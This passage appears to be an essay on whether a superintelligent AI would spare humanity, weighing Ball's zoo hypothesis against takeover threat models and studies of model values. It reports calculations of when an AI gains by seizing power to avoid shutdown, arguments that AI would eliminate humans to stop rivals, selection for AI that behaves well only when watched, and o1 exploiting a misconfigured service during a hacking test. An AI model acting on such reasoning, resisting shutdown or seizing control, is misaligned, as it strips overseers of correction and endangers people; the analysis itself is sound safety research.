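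Patel wasn't convinced that humans were the most interesting thing an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks." That is true, but an AI wouldn't have to choose between humans and rocks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that if an AI found identical robots dull, it could make them different from each other. It could also redesign humans to be as interesting as possible, and Mowshowitz doubts that we would enjoy it. If the AI only wanted to know where humanity was going, it could settle the question most easily by ensuring that humanity had no future.

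Musk's comparison with chimpanzees also fits badly with his hope that AI will be curious about us, because it implies that AI will ignore us as we ignore chimpanzees in the forest. Being ignored hasn't protected chimpanzees much either. People seldom interfere directly in their lives, but they cut down their forests, and the number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014.

If the AI is curious about us, though, it could as easily put us in the laboratory of Ball's "Petri-dish Hypothesis" as in his zoo, because an observer who only watches often can't tell what caused what. Historians still argue about whether plentiful coal, high wages or an overseas empire mattered most to Britain's industrialization, and they can't rerun the eighteenth century without one of them to find out. A superintelligence with enough humans and enough room might be able to run that kind of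 experiment.

A careful scientist would have one reason not to alter the only human civilization, which is that they would then never see what it would have done by itself. But an experimenter can solve that problem by leaving one group alone for comparison, and this would not protect the other groups.

Human curiosity about chimpanzees led people to observe them and experiment on them during the same period. Jane Goodall began watching them in Tanzania in 1960, though she later put out bananas to bring them closer and found that this made them fight more. In 1961 NASA launched a chimpanzee called Ham into space, and for decades researchers infected others with hepatitis to study the disease. The US National Institutes of Health did not decide to retire its last research chimpanzees until 2015. By then a scientific review had found most such experiments unnecessary, and many people had come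 to think them wrong, although curiosity about chimpanzees had not declined.

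## AI is made by humans: threat, selection, dependence and reputation

Humans build AI, and for now they can switch it off, retrain it or replace it. Chimpanzees didn't build the laboratories that kept them and had no way of closing them down. The zoo hypothesis doesn't include this kind of relationship either, because humans didn't create Ball's aliens, who don't need us and have nothing to fear from us.

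Making the stronger party should be an advantage for humans, because they can try to give it a good character. But it also puts them in charge at first, and an AI that wanted something different would have a reason to end their control.

### The next superintelligence

People who have built one superintelligence could build another. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that this alone would give the first one a reason to get rid of us, since a second superintelligence might threaten it even if humans could not. The first could instead watch everyone closely enough to catch anyone building a rival, but clever people would try to evade it, and Soares expects that killing us would be easier.

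Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to cut our chance of seriously inconveniencing it to well below one in a billion. Another commenter imagined several superintelligent police officers for every person, and thought they would need little energy compared with the person's body.

That seems right for an AI that has already spread through the solar system. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 20 times as much power as humans use today, enough to support a great deal of policing. An AI still confined to data centres on Earth would have far less power to spare. Christiano agreed that weaker AI was more dangerous in this respect, because it might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no way to ensure that humans weren't a threat except to kill them. The most dangerous period would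 be when an AI was strong enough to fight humans but not yet to disregard them.

Even if policing humans took few resources, it would be very different from Ball's zoo. To stop eight billion people from building a rival, an AI would have to know what they were all doing and forbid some of it. That would preserve us, but no government has ever interfered with people on such a scale.

### How large the threat has to be

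Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by removing the threat of shutdown. In this model the AI earns a reward r at every step, and at every step there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. A reward one step away is worth γ times as much to it as a reward now, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. If it puts up with the risk, it can expect

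r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over at once, it pays a cost C, misses one reward while it does so, and then earns r at every step for ever, which is worth

−C + γr / (1 − γ)

With a γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, the first figure is about 50r and the second is 99r − C, so the AI would gain by taking over if C were less than about 49r. If the chance of shutdown were one in ten thousand, it would gain nothing by taking over. A less patient AI, with a γ of 0.9, would not gain by taking over to escape the 1% risk, even if C were zero.

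Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes taking over look more tempting than it would be. An AI that strongly objected to seizing power would in effect have a very large C, and would leave the off-switch alone.

An AI could reason this way without wanting our land or sunlight. Even one that could pursue its goals on very little power would lose everything if somebody switched it off. For Ball's aliens p is zero, so they would never have this reason to attack us, however patient they were.

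### A peace that both sides would prefer

A company that owns an AI has good reasons to keep the chance of shutdown high. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth much less to the company than a replacement with 80% overlap. The company will want to retrain or delete the AI, and the law lets it do as it likes with its software. If the AI resisted, it could expect the police and perhaps the army to side with the company.

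Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model this as a game between two players, all humans and all AIs. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, which for humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Ignoring the other side means pursuing one's own goals, and is the closest option in the game to Ball's zoo.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
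|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| The AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

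Salib and Goldstein chose these numbers for illustration, and the outcome depends on them. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking an opponent that was leaving it alone. Peace would then hold as long as each side trusted the other.

Rivals usually find a way to avoid war, because fighting destroys things they both want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) considers whether humans and AI of roughly human ability could also avoid it. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would be better off with any division that gave each of them more than that.

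They might fail to reach such a deal if they disagreed about who would win. If each side thought it had a 70% chance, each would demand at least 56%. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely, because nobody has fought such a war before and an AI's test scores can't be converted into its chances of winning one.

A worse problem is that AI keeps improving. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning today and will have a 90% chance in ten years. Humans who fight now can expect 56%. If they wait, the AI will be able to demand at least 72%, which leaves them 28% at most. The AI could promise today to accept less later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so humans might attack while they still had the advantage. An AI that expected this might attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous.

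Some of the obvious compromises are flawed because they would strengthen one side, which could then use its new strength to reopen the deal. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it will be weaker in every later dispute, and if humans let it improve itself, it will be stronger.

Engineers might find a way for an AI to bind itself to a promise, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. We might therefore have to give up our power to correct the AI, which would be most of our leverage, before we could rely on its promise.

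This dangerous period has no counterpart in the zoo hypothesis. Ball's aliens have been far ahead of us for as long as we have existed, so they don't need a deal and aren't in a race. An AI that humans build has to pass through a stage when the two sides are roughly evenly matched.

### Rights and contracts

Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs some legal rights. They first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, the kind people propose for AIs that might suffer. In their example, this right raises an AI's payoff for working obediently for humans from 0 to 1,500. The AI no longer gains by rebelling, which would bring it only 1,000. Humans get 3,500, still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

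This peace is fragile. If attacking a passive opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would need more than 1,000 to stay obedient, but humans could give up only 999 before they would do better by ignoring it. The AI would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw the right later, since they give something up every year to maintain it.

They therefore propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which companies already have. AIs could then trade us medicines, for example, for computing power. Each trade would leave both sides slightly better off, and after enough trades, both would have more to lose than to gain from a war. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight or keep their abilities secret. They accept that none of this would restrain an AI so powerful that it could destroy us at no risk and had no use for anything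 we made.

If they are right, lasting peace with AI about as strong as us would require constant dealings between the two sides, which Ball's zoo rules out. Leaving each other alone was the only outcome of the first game that neither side could rely on, and trade would replace it with a form of coexistence.

### Which AIs people keep

People choose which AIs to keep, but they have no control over which aliens exist. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky expects people to keep ambitious AIs, which is why he thinks a company would replace the AI that hid in the woods.

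Yudkowsky thinks that training AI on difficult problems makes it ambitious. He cites OpenAI's 2024 tests of its model o1 on hacking exercises, in which the model had to break into a program and find a secret. In one exercise the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured service, used it to start a new copy of the program and had that copy print the secret. OpenAI had trained o1 to notice its errors and try other approaches. Yudkowsky doubts that a company could build an AI that solves hard problems without this persistence.

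Others expect buyers and regulators to select for AIs that people can trust. Companies already train models to be helpful and kind, and inspect them before release. Customers want assistants they can rely on, and governments will probably supervise AI more closely as it becomes more important.

Both could be right, because people often want ambition and restraint together. Shepherds, for example, bred dogs that would work all day without eating the sheep. The difficulty comes when an AI could do better by breaking a rule and nobody is checking. If it breaks the rule, people may still trust it for some time, as a shepherd may trust a dog that kills lambs only at night.

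*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a more exact condition. If AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, AI stays aligned with us only as long as misaligned versions are reliably penalized. The penalty could come from monitors who catch them, developers who retire them or customers who go elsewhere. If a selfish version spreads 10% faster than an honest one, people would have to remove at least one in eleven of its copies in each generation to keep its share from growing. This could get harder over time, because the surviving copies would be the ones that were hardest to detect.

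The answer depends mainly on whether people can tell a trustworthy AI from one that behaves well only when watched, and whether they will give up a more capable model because they don't trust it. They would need to do both while they could still replace the AI. The threat of replacement selects for good behaviour, but it also gives a misaligned AI a reason to fight.

Neither kind of selection would favour the restraint of Ball's aliens. People don't buy AI in order to be left alone by it.

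### Robbing people who can stop working

Thompson considers what would happen if humans lost control but still produced something the AI wanted. In his example, the AI doesn't care about people but needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. If a government can punish theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then looks at three cases without this protection.

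In the first, no government can punish the AI, but other equally strong AIs control the areas nearby and people can move. The AI can steal everything and get S, after which people leave and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, in every period. S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. If δ is the value to the AI of a gain one period away, compared with the same gain now, skimming is at least as good when

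T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

For example, if S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI will skim as long as δ is at least 0.5.

In the second case, a single AI rules everywhere, so nobody can flee. The same formula applies, but s is now low because people produce less, not because they leave. A patient AI therefore taxes them, and might promise to limit the tax if that would make them work harder.

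In the third, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care what people produce later. People respond by producing only enough to live on, a response Thompson takes from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in west central Africa before colonial rule. A patient AI then pays people in advance and waits for the goods, while an impatient one ignores them.

This last outcome is the only one in Thompson's model that much resembles Ball's zoo. The AI leaves people alone, but they have to stay poor to ensure that it does.

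Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and need never die. But in Saklakov's model, patience makes an AI more likely to seize power. The two results are compatible, because a patient AI might first remove our ability to shut it down and then tax us for as long as we were useful.

The argument fails once human output is worth less than what the AI could get without us. Suppose the AI could clear people off their land and have machines produce L there in every later period. L then takes the place of s in the formula. If L is 7, more than the 6 the AI gets from taxing people, δ would have to be at least 4/3, but it can't be more than 1. No amount of patience would save us then, and a more patient AI would have even more to gain from the machines. Threatening to stop work wouldn't help either, because the AI could still take the land even if people kept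 their storehouses empty.

Thompson replies that the AI would have better things to do than produce zinc and would leave such work to us. But as with Yudkowsky's sausages and buns, our work might still be worth less than the land that feeds us. Salib and Goldstein have a similar hope but admit that if AI ran short of something humans also need, such as energy, keeping us alive could be more trouble than it was worth. They suggest that a powerful AI might solve this by building fusion reactors, which would supply energy but also heat the planet.

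Thompson also argues that a patient owner would give enslaved people food, health care and education if that made them more productive. But an owner's self-interest protects workers only if replacing them costs more than looking after them. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean had a lasting interest in what enslaved people produced, yet they worked so many of them to death that they had to keep buying more.

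### When the AI no longer needs us

Both sides gain when Thompson's AI trades with people, but the people it skims or taxes would have been better off if it had never existed. Mohseni uses this comparison as the test, asking when humans would do at least as well as they did before AI. A deal can fail this test even if it is peaceful and both sides accept it. Someone who hands a mugger their wallet prefers that to a fight, but would rather not have met the mugger.

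In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. If humans get too little to keep working, the AI operates at only a fraction θ of its full productivity. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them. An AI with no concern for humans will therefore give up at most a share 1 − θ of the resources to keep them working, since beyond that it would do better alone.

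Suppose that AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. Humans then need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. If that quarter is also enough to keep them working, a deal that benefits both sides is possible whenever θ is below 0.75, however capable the AI is in other ways. Even an AI that was brilliant at everything else would have to treat us well if only humans could run the factories that made its chips.

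Once θ reaches 1, humans would have to be able to threaten the AI with losses. In the same example, they would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of everything it could produce. As the AI became more productive, the same act of sabotage would destroy a smaller share of its potential output. Relying on the threat would also be dangerous, because it gives the AI a reason to remove humans.

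After that, humans would be as well off as before only if the AI cared about them. Mohseni measures this by the weight α that the AI gives to human welfare, with 1 − α going to its own goals. If the AI needed nothing from us, it would leave us that quarter only if α were at least 28% at a capability of 1, or at least 97.5% at a capability of 100. The percentages depend on the units, but the required α approaches 100% as capability rises, provided that the AI's own uses for resources grow without limit compared with ours.

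Christiano expected a very slight concern for humans to be enough, but he and Mohseni partly mean different things by concern. Christiano's AI is like someone who gives a fixed share of their income to good causes, and so gives more as they get richer. It could make us very comfortable by leaving us a trillionth of everything. Mohseni's AI compares its own possible use of each piece of land with ours, so as it gets smarter, it has less reason to leave us any. Mohseni also counts concern as enough only if humans live as well as before, which requires much more than survival.

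Mohseni notes that others have argued an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. It would have no reason to enslave them, but on Earth it could still have reason to take their land.

Biology has a few examples of unequal partners that stayed together. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria and have lasted well over a billion years inside other cells. But most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus, so the host controls them. In a similar arrangement with AI, humans could be either the host or the mitochondria.

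### What makers and made owe each other

Parents also make beings that may grow stronger than they are, and philosophers disagree about what grown children owe them. Some say children owe a debt, though the children never agreed to it. Others say they owe gratitude, at least if their parents acted for their sake. Jane English argued in 1979 that grown children owe nothing for past sacrifices, and that whatever duties they have come from continuing friendship. Simon Keller argued in 2006 that the duty comes from goods that parents and children can get only from each other.

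None of these views implies that AI owes us much. It didn't ask to exist, and it already works for its makers without pay. Companies build it mostly to sell its services, which gives it little reason to be grateful. English's view is perhaps the most hopeful, because it implies that humans and AI could come to owe each other something by treating each other well.

It's easier to argue that the makers have duties. In 2015 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagined someone who builds a robot with a mind like a human's, pays $10 a month to run it, and later decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead. The owner tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that doesn't excuse shutting it down. They argue that we would owe such an AI more than we owe a human stranger, because we would be responsible for its existence and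 largely for its character.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to avoid such questions, since nobody can say which AIs, if any, have minds that matter morally. They instead defend AI rights on the grounds that these make humans safer, and they think the same rights would protect an AI's welfare if it has any.

A duty restrains only those who care about their duties, and a misaligned AI might not. If an AI did care, it could reasonably consider how its makers had treated it, whereas Ball's aliens have no such history with us.

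### A good name among strangers

Even an AI that felt it owed us nothing might spare us for the sake of its reputation. One argument starts from Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilizations expand very fast but are so far away that their light hasn't reached us yet. An AI spreading out from Earth could then expect to meet these civilizations, perhaps after hundreds of millions of years. They might look at how it had treated the people who made it to judge whether it was safe to deal with. The AI couldn't undo killing us, and keeping us alive would take few resources, so it might do so just in case.

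The AI wouldn't have to be sure that anyone was out there. It might also suspect that it was in a simulation whose operators wanted to see how it treated weaker beings.

How far this would move an AI depends on how it makes decisions:

- *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that will bring about the best results. An AI that followed it would spare us only if it expected this to cause something useful, such as better terms from a neighbour. It would lose interest in us as soon as that stopped being likely.
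- *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Sparing us would be good news if it showed that the AI was the sort that gets on with others. But if most of the AIs that survive are ruthless, killing us could be good news too.
- *Functional decision theory*, like the related updateless theory, recommends choosing as if for everyone who reasons in the same way. If this AI spares its makers, then AIs elsewhere that think alike will have spared theirs, and it may prefer neighbours of that kind because they would be easier to live with.

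Functional decision theory gives an AI the strongest reason to preserve humans, but only if the AI believes it has much in common with unknown agents in other galaxies.

One objection is that keeping us might be dangerous for an AI, since we could build a second superintelligence or side with a rival when one arrived. Another is that other civilizations might think us too unimportant to care what happened to us. A third is that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, and so wouldn't need to judge each other by how they had treated their makers. The usual reply is that an AI would be reluctant to let a stranger inspect its mind, because the stranger might find weaknesses to exploit.

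The most awkward objection is that the AI could fake the evidence. It could kill us and invent a happy history, or keep some of us alive and force us to look happy. Observers who expected this wouldn't believe what they saw, so the AI would have no reason to keep us alive to impress them. Supporters of the argument admit they have no strong answer.

The small sacrifice is a problem here too, because sparing humans is weak evidence of an AI's character if it takes less than a billionth of the resources the AI could have. Similarly, a $77 gift from Bernard Arnault would be no reason to trust him with your savings. To show good character, an AI would have to treat us far more generously than our survival required, but an AI that only wanted insurance would have less reason to do that.

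The aliens in Ball's zoo hypothesis would do little to deter an AI from destroying us. If they are already watching the Earth and never interfere, they would have to let it happen, just as they would have to let us destroy ourselves. An AI that knew this would have only later punishment to fear, such as exclusion from the Galactic Club, and only if the aliens' rule against interference allowed it.

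*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, develops a broader version of the idea. He thinks there may well be a "cosmic host" of advanced civilizations, superintelligences or other powerful beings whose preferences or agreements set norms for the universe. If so, we would have moral and selfish reasons to build an AI that respects those norms, and it might be arrogant to insist that human wishes always come first.

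Nobody knows what such norms would be. They might include a rule against killing one's makers, which would give an AI a reason to spare us even if it didn't like us. But an AI that put the host's wishes above ours would protect us only as long as the host wanted it to.

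## Do AI systems inherit human restraint towards weaker beings?

Nobody knows what Bostrom's cosmic host or Ball's aliens want. Ball guessed at what his aliens want from how humans treat nature reserves and uncontacted peoples. But aliens would have their own history, and there is no particular reason they would share our habits. An AI might well share them, because it learns from what humans wrote, including the arguments for setting up those reserves. Human examples are therefore better evidence about AI than about aliens.

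Inherited restraint could help the transfer argument more than any other difference. People sometimes leave weaker beings alone because they think it would be wrong to interfere. A superintelligence that had absorbed this attitude would have a reason to spare us even when we were in its way. Researchers can also test today's models for the attitude by asking a model the same question a thousand times.

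A model acquires its values, if that is the right word, in two stages. During pretraining it learns to predict a vast body of mostly human text, whether the writer is a saint, a swindler or a colonial governor. The company developing the model then trains it to behave like one character, usually a considerate assistant. Restraint towards weaker beings could come from the text or from the company's choice of character.

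### A small amount of kindness

Christiano thought that a very slight concern for humans would be enough for an AI to spare us, and he explained why he expected that concern in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He argued that humans show kindness, by which he meant giving some weight to what existing weak beings want, "even when those agents are weak enough to be powerless". We kill cows because we get something out of it, but we wouldn't kill them for nothing, and he was confident that we collectively devote far more than a millionth of our resources to what weaker creatures want. So anyone who is sure that AI would devote less than a trillionth must think it at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have been able to examine.

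Yudkowsky thinks human kindness is an accident with many causes. Our ancestors had to trade favours, lived mostly among allies, couldn't tell exactly who was related to whom, and understood other people partly by imagining being them. Aliens might have lacked some of these causes, and AI would lack nearly all of them.

Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the same list. If many separate causes each add a little kindness, a species that gets little from some will probably get more from others. Suppose each cause adds one unit on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and the amounts follow a bell curve. With a single cause, about one species in six would have no kindness. With ten independent causes, the total averages 10 units with a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so about one species in 1,300 would have none.

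That argument is decent for aliens but weaker for AI, which isn't an animal that lives in groups and so might lack all ten causes at once. Christiano replied that AI has its own causes of kindness. It is trained in a setting that rewards kindness to humans, it imitates people who are kind, and everyone expects it at least to seem kind. AI companies are also trying to make AI kind to us, whereas our kindness to other species evolved without anyone intending it.

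He conceded that an AI will eventually stop being kind if kindness keeps lowering its scores in training. Evolution shaped us while we were fairly stupid, but companies go on training AI as it gets smarter.

### An octopus civilization

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the AI safety forum LessWrong, illustrates the hopeful case in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* with a civilization of intelligent octopuses. If we came across one, and sparing it took almost no resources and posed no risk to us, most of us wouldn't want to let the octopuses die out or suffer. Nesov thinks that pretraining on human data, or even half-successful attempts to instill good values, might give AI about that much goodwill towards us. We would then live comfortably on a tiny share of the universe while AI ran the rest, which Nesov considers an enormous loss.

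Factory farms look like a strong objection, since humans treat tens of billions of animals badly every year. Nesov answers that these animals suffer because we want their meat and eggs, whereas a superintelligence would need nothing from us.

One reader pointed instead to indigenous peoples and to species that humans drove to extinction, and asked why an AI that learned from us should behave any better. Another replied that people put some effort into saving endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would keep us in existence. The first reader agreed, but added that we wouldn't get to choose what that existence was like. Nesov accepts that an AI that devoted very few resources to us might even let everyone now alive die, and preserve the species by rebuilding it later from genetic data and internet archives.

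A lot also depends on what counts as a civilization. Real octopuses can open jars and recognize individual keepers, but we still catch several hundred thousand tonnes of them a year. A superintelligence might feel the same way about civilizations as we do, but not consider human society to be one.

### The Ant Queen

*Cosmopolitan values don't come free* is mostly a pair of parables. In one, humans travelling among the stars meet the Ant Queen's Horde. The drones say they would love to kill the humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too strong, so they suggest trading instead. When the humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect each other, the drones say no, "that's a you thing".

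Soares doesn't mind if the future belongs to strange minds that enjoy themselves in ways he can't understand. He argues that wishing such minds well is a human value, and that an AI will share it only if someone manages to instill it.

The parable is a better argument against Ball's zoo than against the idea that AI inherits human restraint, because the Ant Queen didn't learn from human books. Soares's doubts about AI appear in the other parable, where a program that learned to predict text becomes superintelligent and burns everyone for fuel. It then fills the galaxies with puppet shows of vaguely human figures dancing for no audience. The program has learned something from us, but in a distorted form that is worthless to us.

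In the comments, Soares returned to his worry that an AI with some concern for us would redesign us, and argued that people have the same urge. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if humans met a young alien species, we would teach it about friendship rather than leave it alone. Christiano thought this was unfair to ordinary people, who he said ask those they are trying to help whether they want the help, and try something else if the answer is no.

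Another commenter asked, "Isn't the worst case scenario just leaving the aliens alone?" Someone who cares about a creature but isn't sure what would be good for it can always do nothing. This may be the best argument that kindness would lead to a zoo, and it works well between the stars. It works less well on Earth, because an AI that wasn't sure what was good for us would still need space for its power stations on the planet we live on.

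The exchange moved Soares slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them. Others in the thread worried that if AI inherits a trace of our kindness, it might also inherit a trace of our pleasure in having power over others or in watching our enemies suffer. Christiano agreed that this was possible, since he had only denied that AI would be completely indifferent. People can also be kind to animals without caring whether any exist. One commenter, who likes chickens and would give up a lot to end factory farming, wouldn't mind at all if the future contained no chickens.

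Sceptics also object that people are often kind only to members of their own group. People who were gentle with their neighbours have taken part in conquest and slavery, usually after deciding that the victims didn't matter. An AI that learned to imitate people in general would have learned this selective kindness too.

### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, is probably the closest thing on Earth to Ball's zoo. It is about the size of Manhattan and has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants. A 1956 Indian regulation forbids outsiders to land without permission, and the authorities try to keep boats a few miles away. This policy limits interference, but it doesn't hide the outside world from the islanders, who have seen ships and helicopters.

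India has two main reasons for the rule. The islanders have probably had little exposure to common infections, so measles or flu could kill many of them. They have also shown that they don't want visitors, usually by shooting arrows at them. When a helicopter crew went to check whether the islanders had survived the 2004 tsunami, a man on the beach shot at the helicopter with a bow.

People arrived at this policy slowly. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took an elderly couple and four children from the island to Port Blair. The couple fell ill and died, and he sent the children home with presents. On the neighbouring islands, the Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when the British settled there in the 1850s, and about 20 a century later. India then spent almost 30 years sending anthropologists to North Sentinel with coconuts. The islanders finally took coconuts from the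 visitors' hands in 1991, and India ended the visits in the mid-1990s. An AI could at least learn from this history and adopt the present policy from the start.

Two Americans have broken the rule since then. In November 2018 John Allen Chau, a 26-year-old missionary, paid fishermen to take him to the island to bring Christianity to its people, and the islanders killed him. In March 2025 Mykhailo Polyakov, 24, reached it in an inflatable boat. He blew a whistle offshore to attract attention, spent about five minutes on the beach and left a can of Diet Coke and a coconut. He saw nobody, and the police arrested him two days later.

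Chau wanted to save the islanders' souls, and Polyakov seems to have wanted an adventure. Concern for weaker people and curiosity about them led these men ashore, where either could have started an epidemic, even though the same motives are supposed to make the powerful hold back.

India's restraint is also easier because it wants very little from North Sentinel. In 2022 the same government approved a port, an airport, a power plant and a new town on Great Nicobar, a much larger island to the south, where a few hundred Shompen live in the forest and mostly avoid outsiders. The government says the project won't displace them, but 39 genocide scholars warned in 2024 that it would be a death sentence for them. An AI that learned restraint from India might leave people alone only where it had no use for their land.

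### What models say

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what AI models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B".

To turn these answers into values, they gave each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and looked for the numbers that best predicted the choices. The probability of choosing x over y is then

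P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Two outcomes with equal means give 50%, and a mean one standard deviation higher than the other gives 84%. The larger a model was, the better this formula predicted its choices. The largest models also hardly ever had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked about different amounts of the same thing, such as N lives in a given country, and fitted the curve

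U = a ln(N) + b

Two such curves can be used to calculate how much of one thing is worth a given amount of another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, valued its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs more than that of some humans. It also valued one life in Japan about as highly as ten in the United States, though it might well have denied this if asked directly.

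These exchange rates are less extreme than they sound. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life to two adds as much value as going from a million to two million, which would be a bad rule for medical decisions. If both curves have the same a, a tenfold exchange rate between countries amounts to only a sixth of the difference between saving one person and saving a million. The model's answers may also have reflected how the sentences sounded. Still, presumably nobody at OpenAI meant the model to rank people by nationality, so it seems to have picked up preferences that its makers didn't choose.

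It isn't clear that models have a settled view of whose interests count for more. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models choose which of two moral values to violate, and most sets of choices gave only a weak or unstable ranking. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examined which questions and tasks 20 models chose, and found that more capable models less often made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model might therefore have consistent preferences about which questions to answer without having a firm view about whom to save.

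In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already given to people. In one set, two boats are sinking, one with humans aboard and the other with dogs or pigs. The models nearly always chose to save one human over as many as 100 animals. This preference was stronger than that of adults and far stronger than that of children.

In another set of scenarios, a human and a chimpanzee were dying and there was medicine for only one. People favoured the human even when the chimpanzee was more intelligent. The models had no preference when both were equally intelligent, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee when it was more intelligent. Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that mentioning intelligence may have led the models to give it too much weight. But if AI does value lives by intelligence, that is bad for humans, because we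 would be less intelligent than a superintelligence.

The same study also offers good evidence that models copy human habits about which animals to treat kindly. Four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, they complied 59% of the time for pigs, cows and chickens, and refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins. This difference reflects the custom in the countries where most of the English text comes from. Nothing about the animals themselves explains it, since pigs are at least as clever as dogs.

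### Whose side an AI is on

An AI might also reserve its sympathy for machines because they are most like itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports 72 experiments in which models tended to associate themselves with good things, much as people do. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers altered models to make them claim to be conscious. The altered models attributed far more of a mind to chatbots and other technology than people do, but only slightly more to animals.

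In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to imagine they were androids. When they could sacrifice another android to save a human, every model did so at least 94% of the time. But when they had to shoot an android to get information that would keep humans safe, seven of the 12 usually refused. Refusal rates ranged from 0% for GPT-4.1 mini to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the models don't consistently put humans first. But in a third version, where the models had to choose between saving an android and saving information that could save a human, all of them usually gave up the android. A kinder explanation is therefore that many of them objected to shooting somebody. Similarly, many people who would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five wouldn't push that person under it. If AI has inherited this reluctance to kill directly,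 that is one of the better things it could have got from us.

The study also compared text versions of some dilemmas with fuller versions from a video game that included pictures and dialogue. Nine of the 12 models made significantly different choices between the two, so a model's choices in a text dilemma are a poor guide even to its choices in a game.

### What models do when kindness has a price

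Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, whereas *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) made nine models choose between saving fuel and sparing animals. The models drove tractors in a simple farm game where the aim was to bring in corn. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model had to choose between driving over it, which took no fuel, and going around it, which usually took 2 units. In the paper's example, a tractor began with 208 units, and no tractor ever ran out. Hitting a rock used up 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so they understood the game.

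The instructions said that the crew would be scored on its harvest, its teamwork and its morality, and didn't mention animals. Brazilek and colleagues then repeated the game with the part about morality taken out. Six models that reason before answering gave usable results both times:

| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
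| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |

This comes close to a direct test of Christiano's claim, because going around a pig used about 1% of a tank of fuel, which the tractor could spare. Most of these models went around the pig when reminded about morality, but hardly any did without the reminder. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty mentioned in the instructions, and concluded that "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

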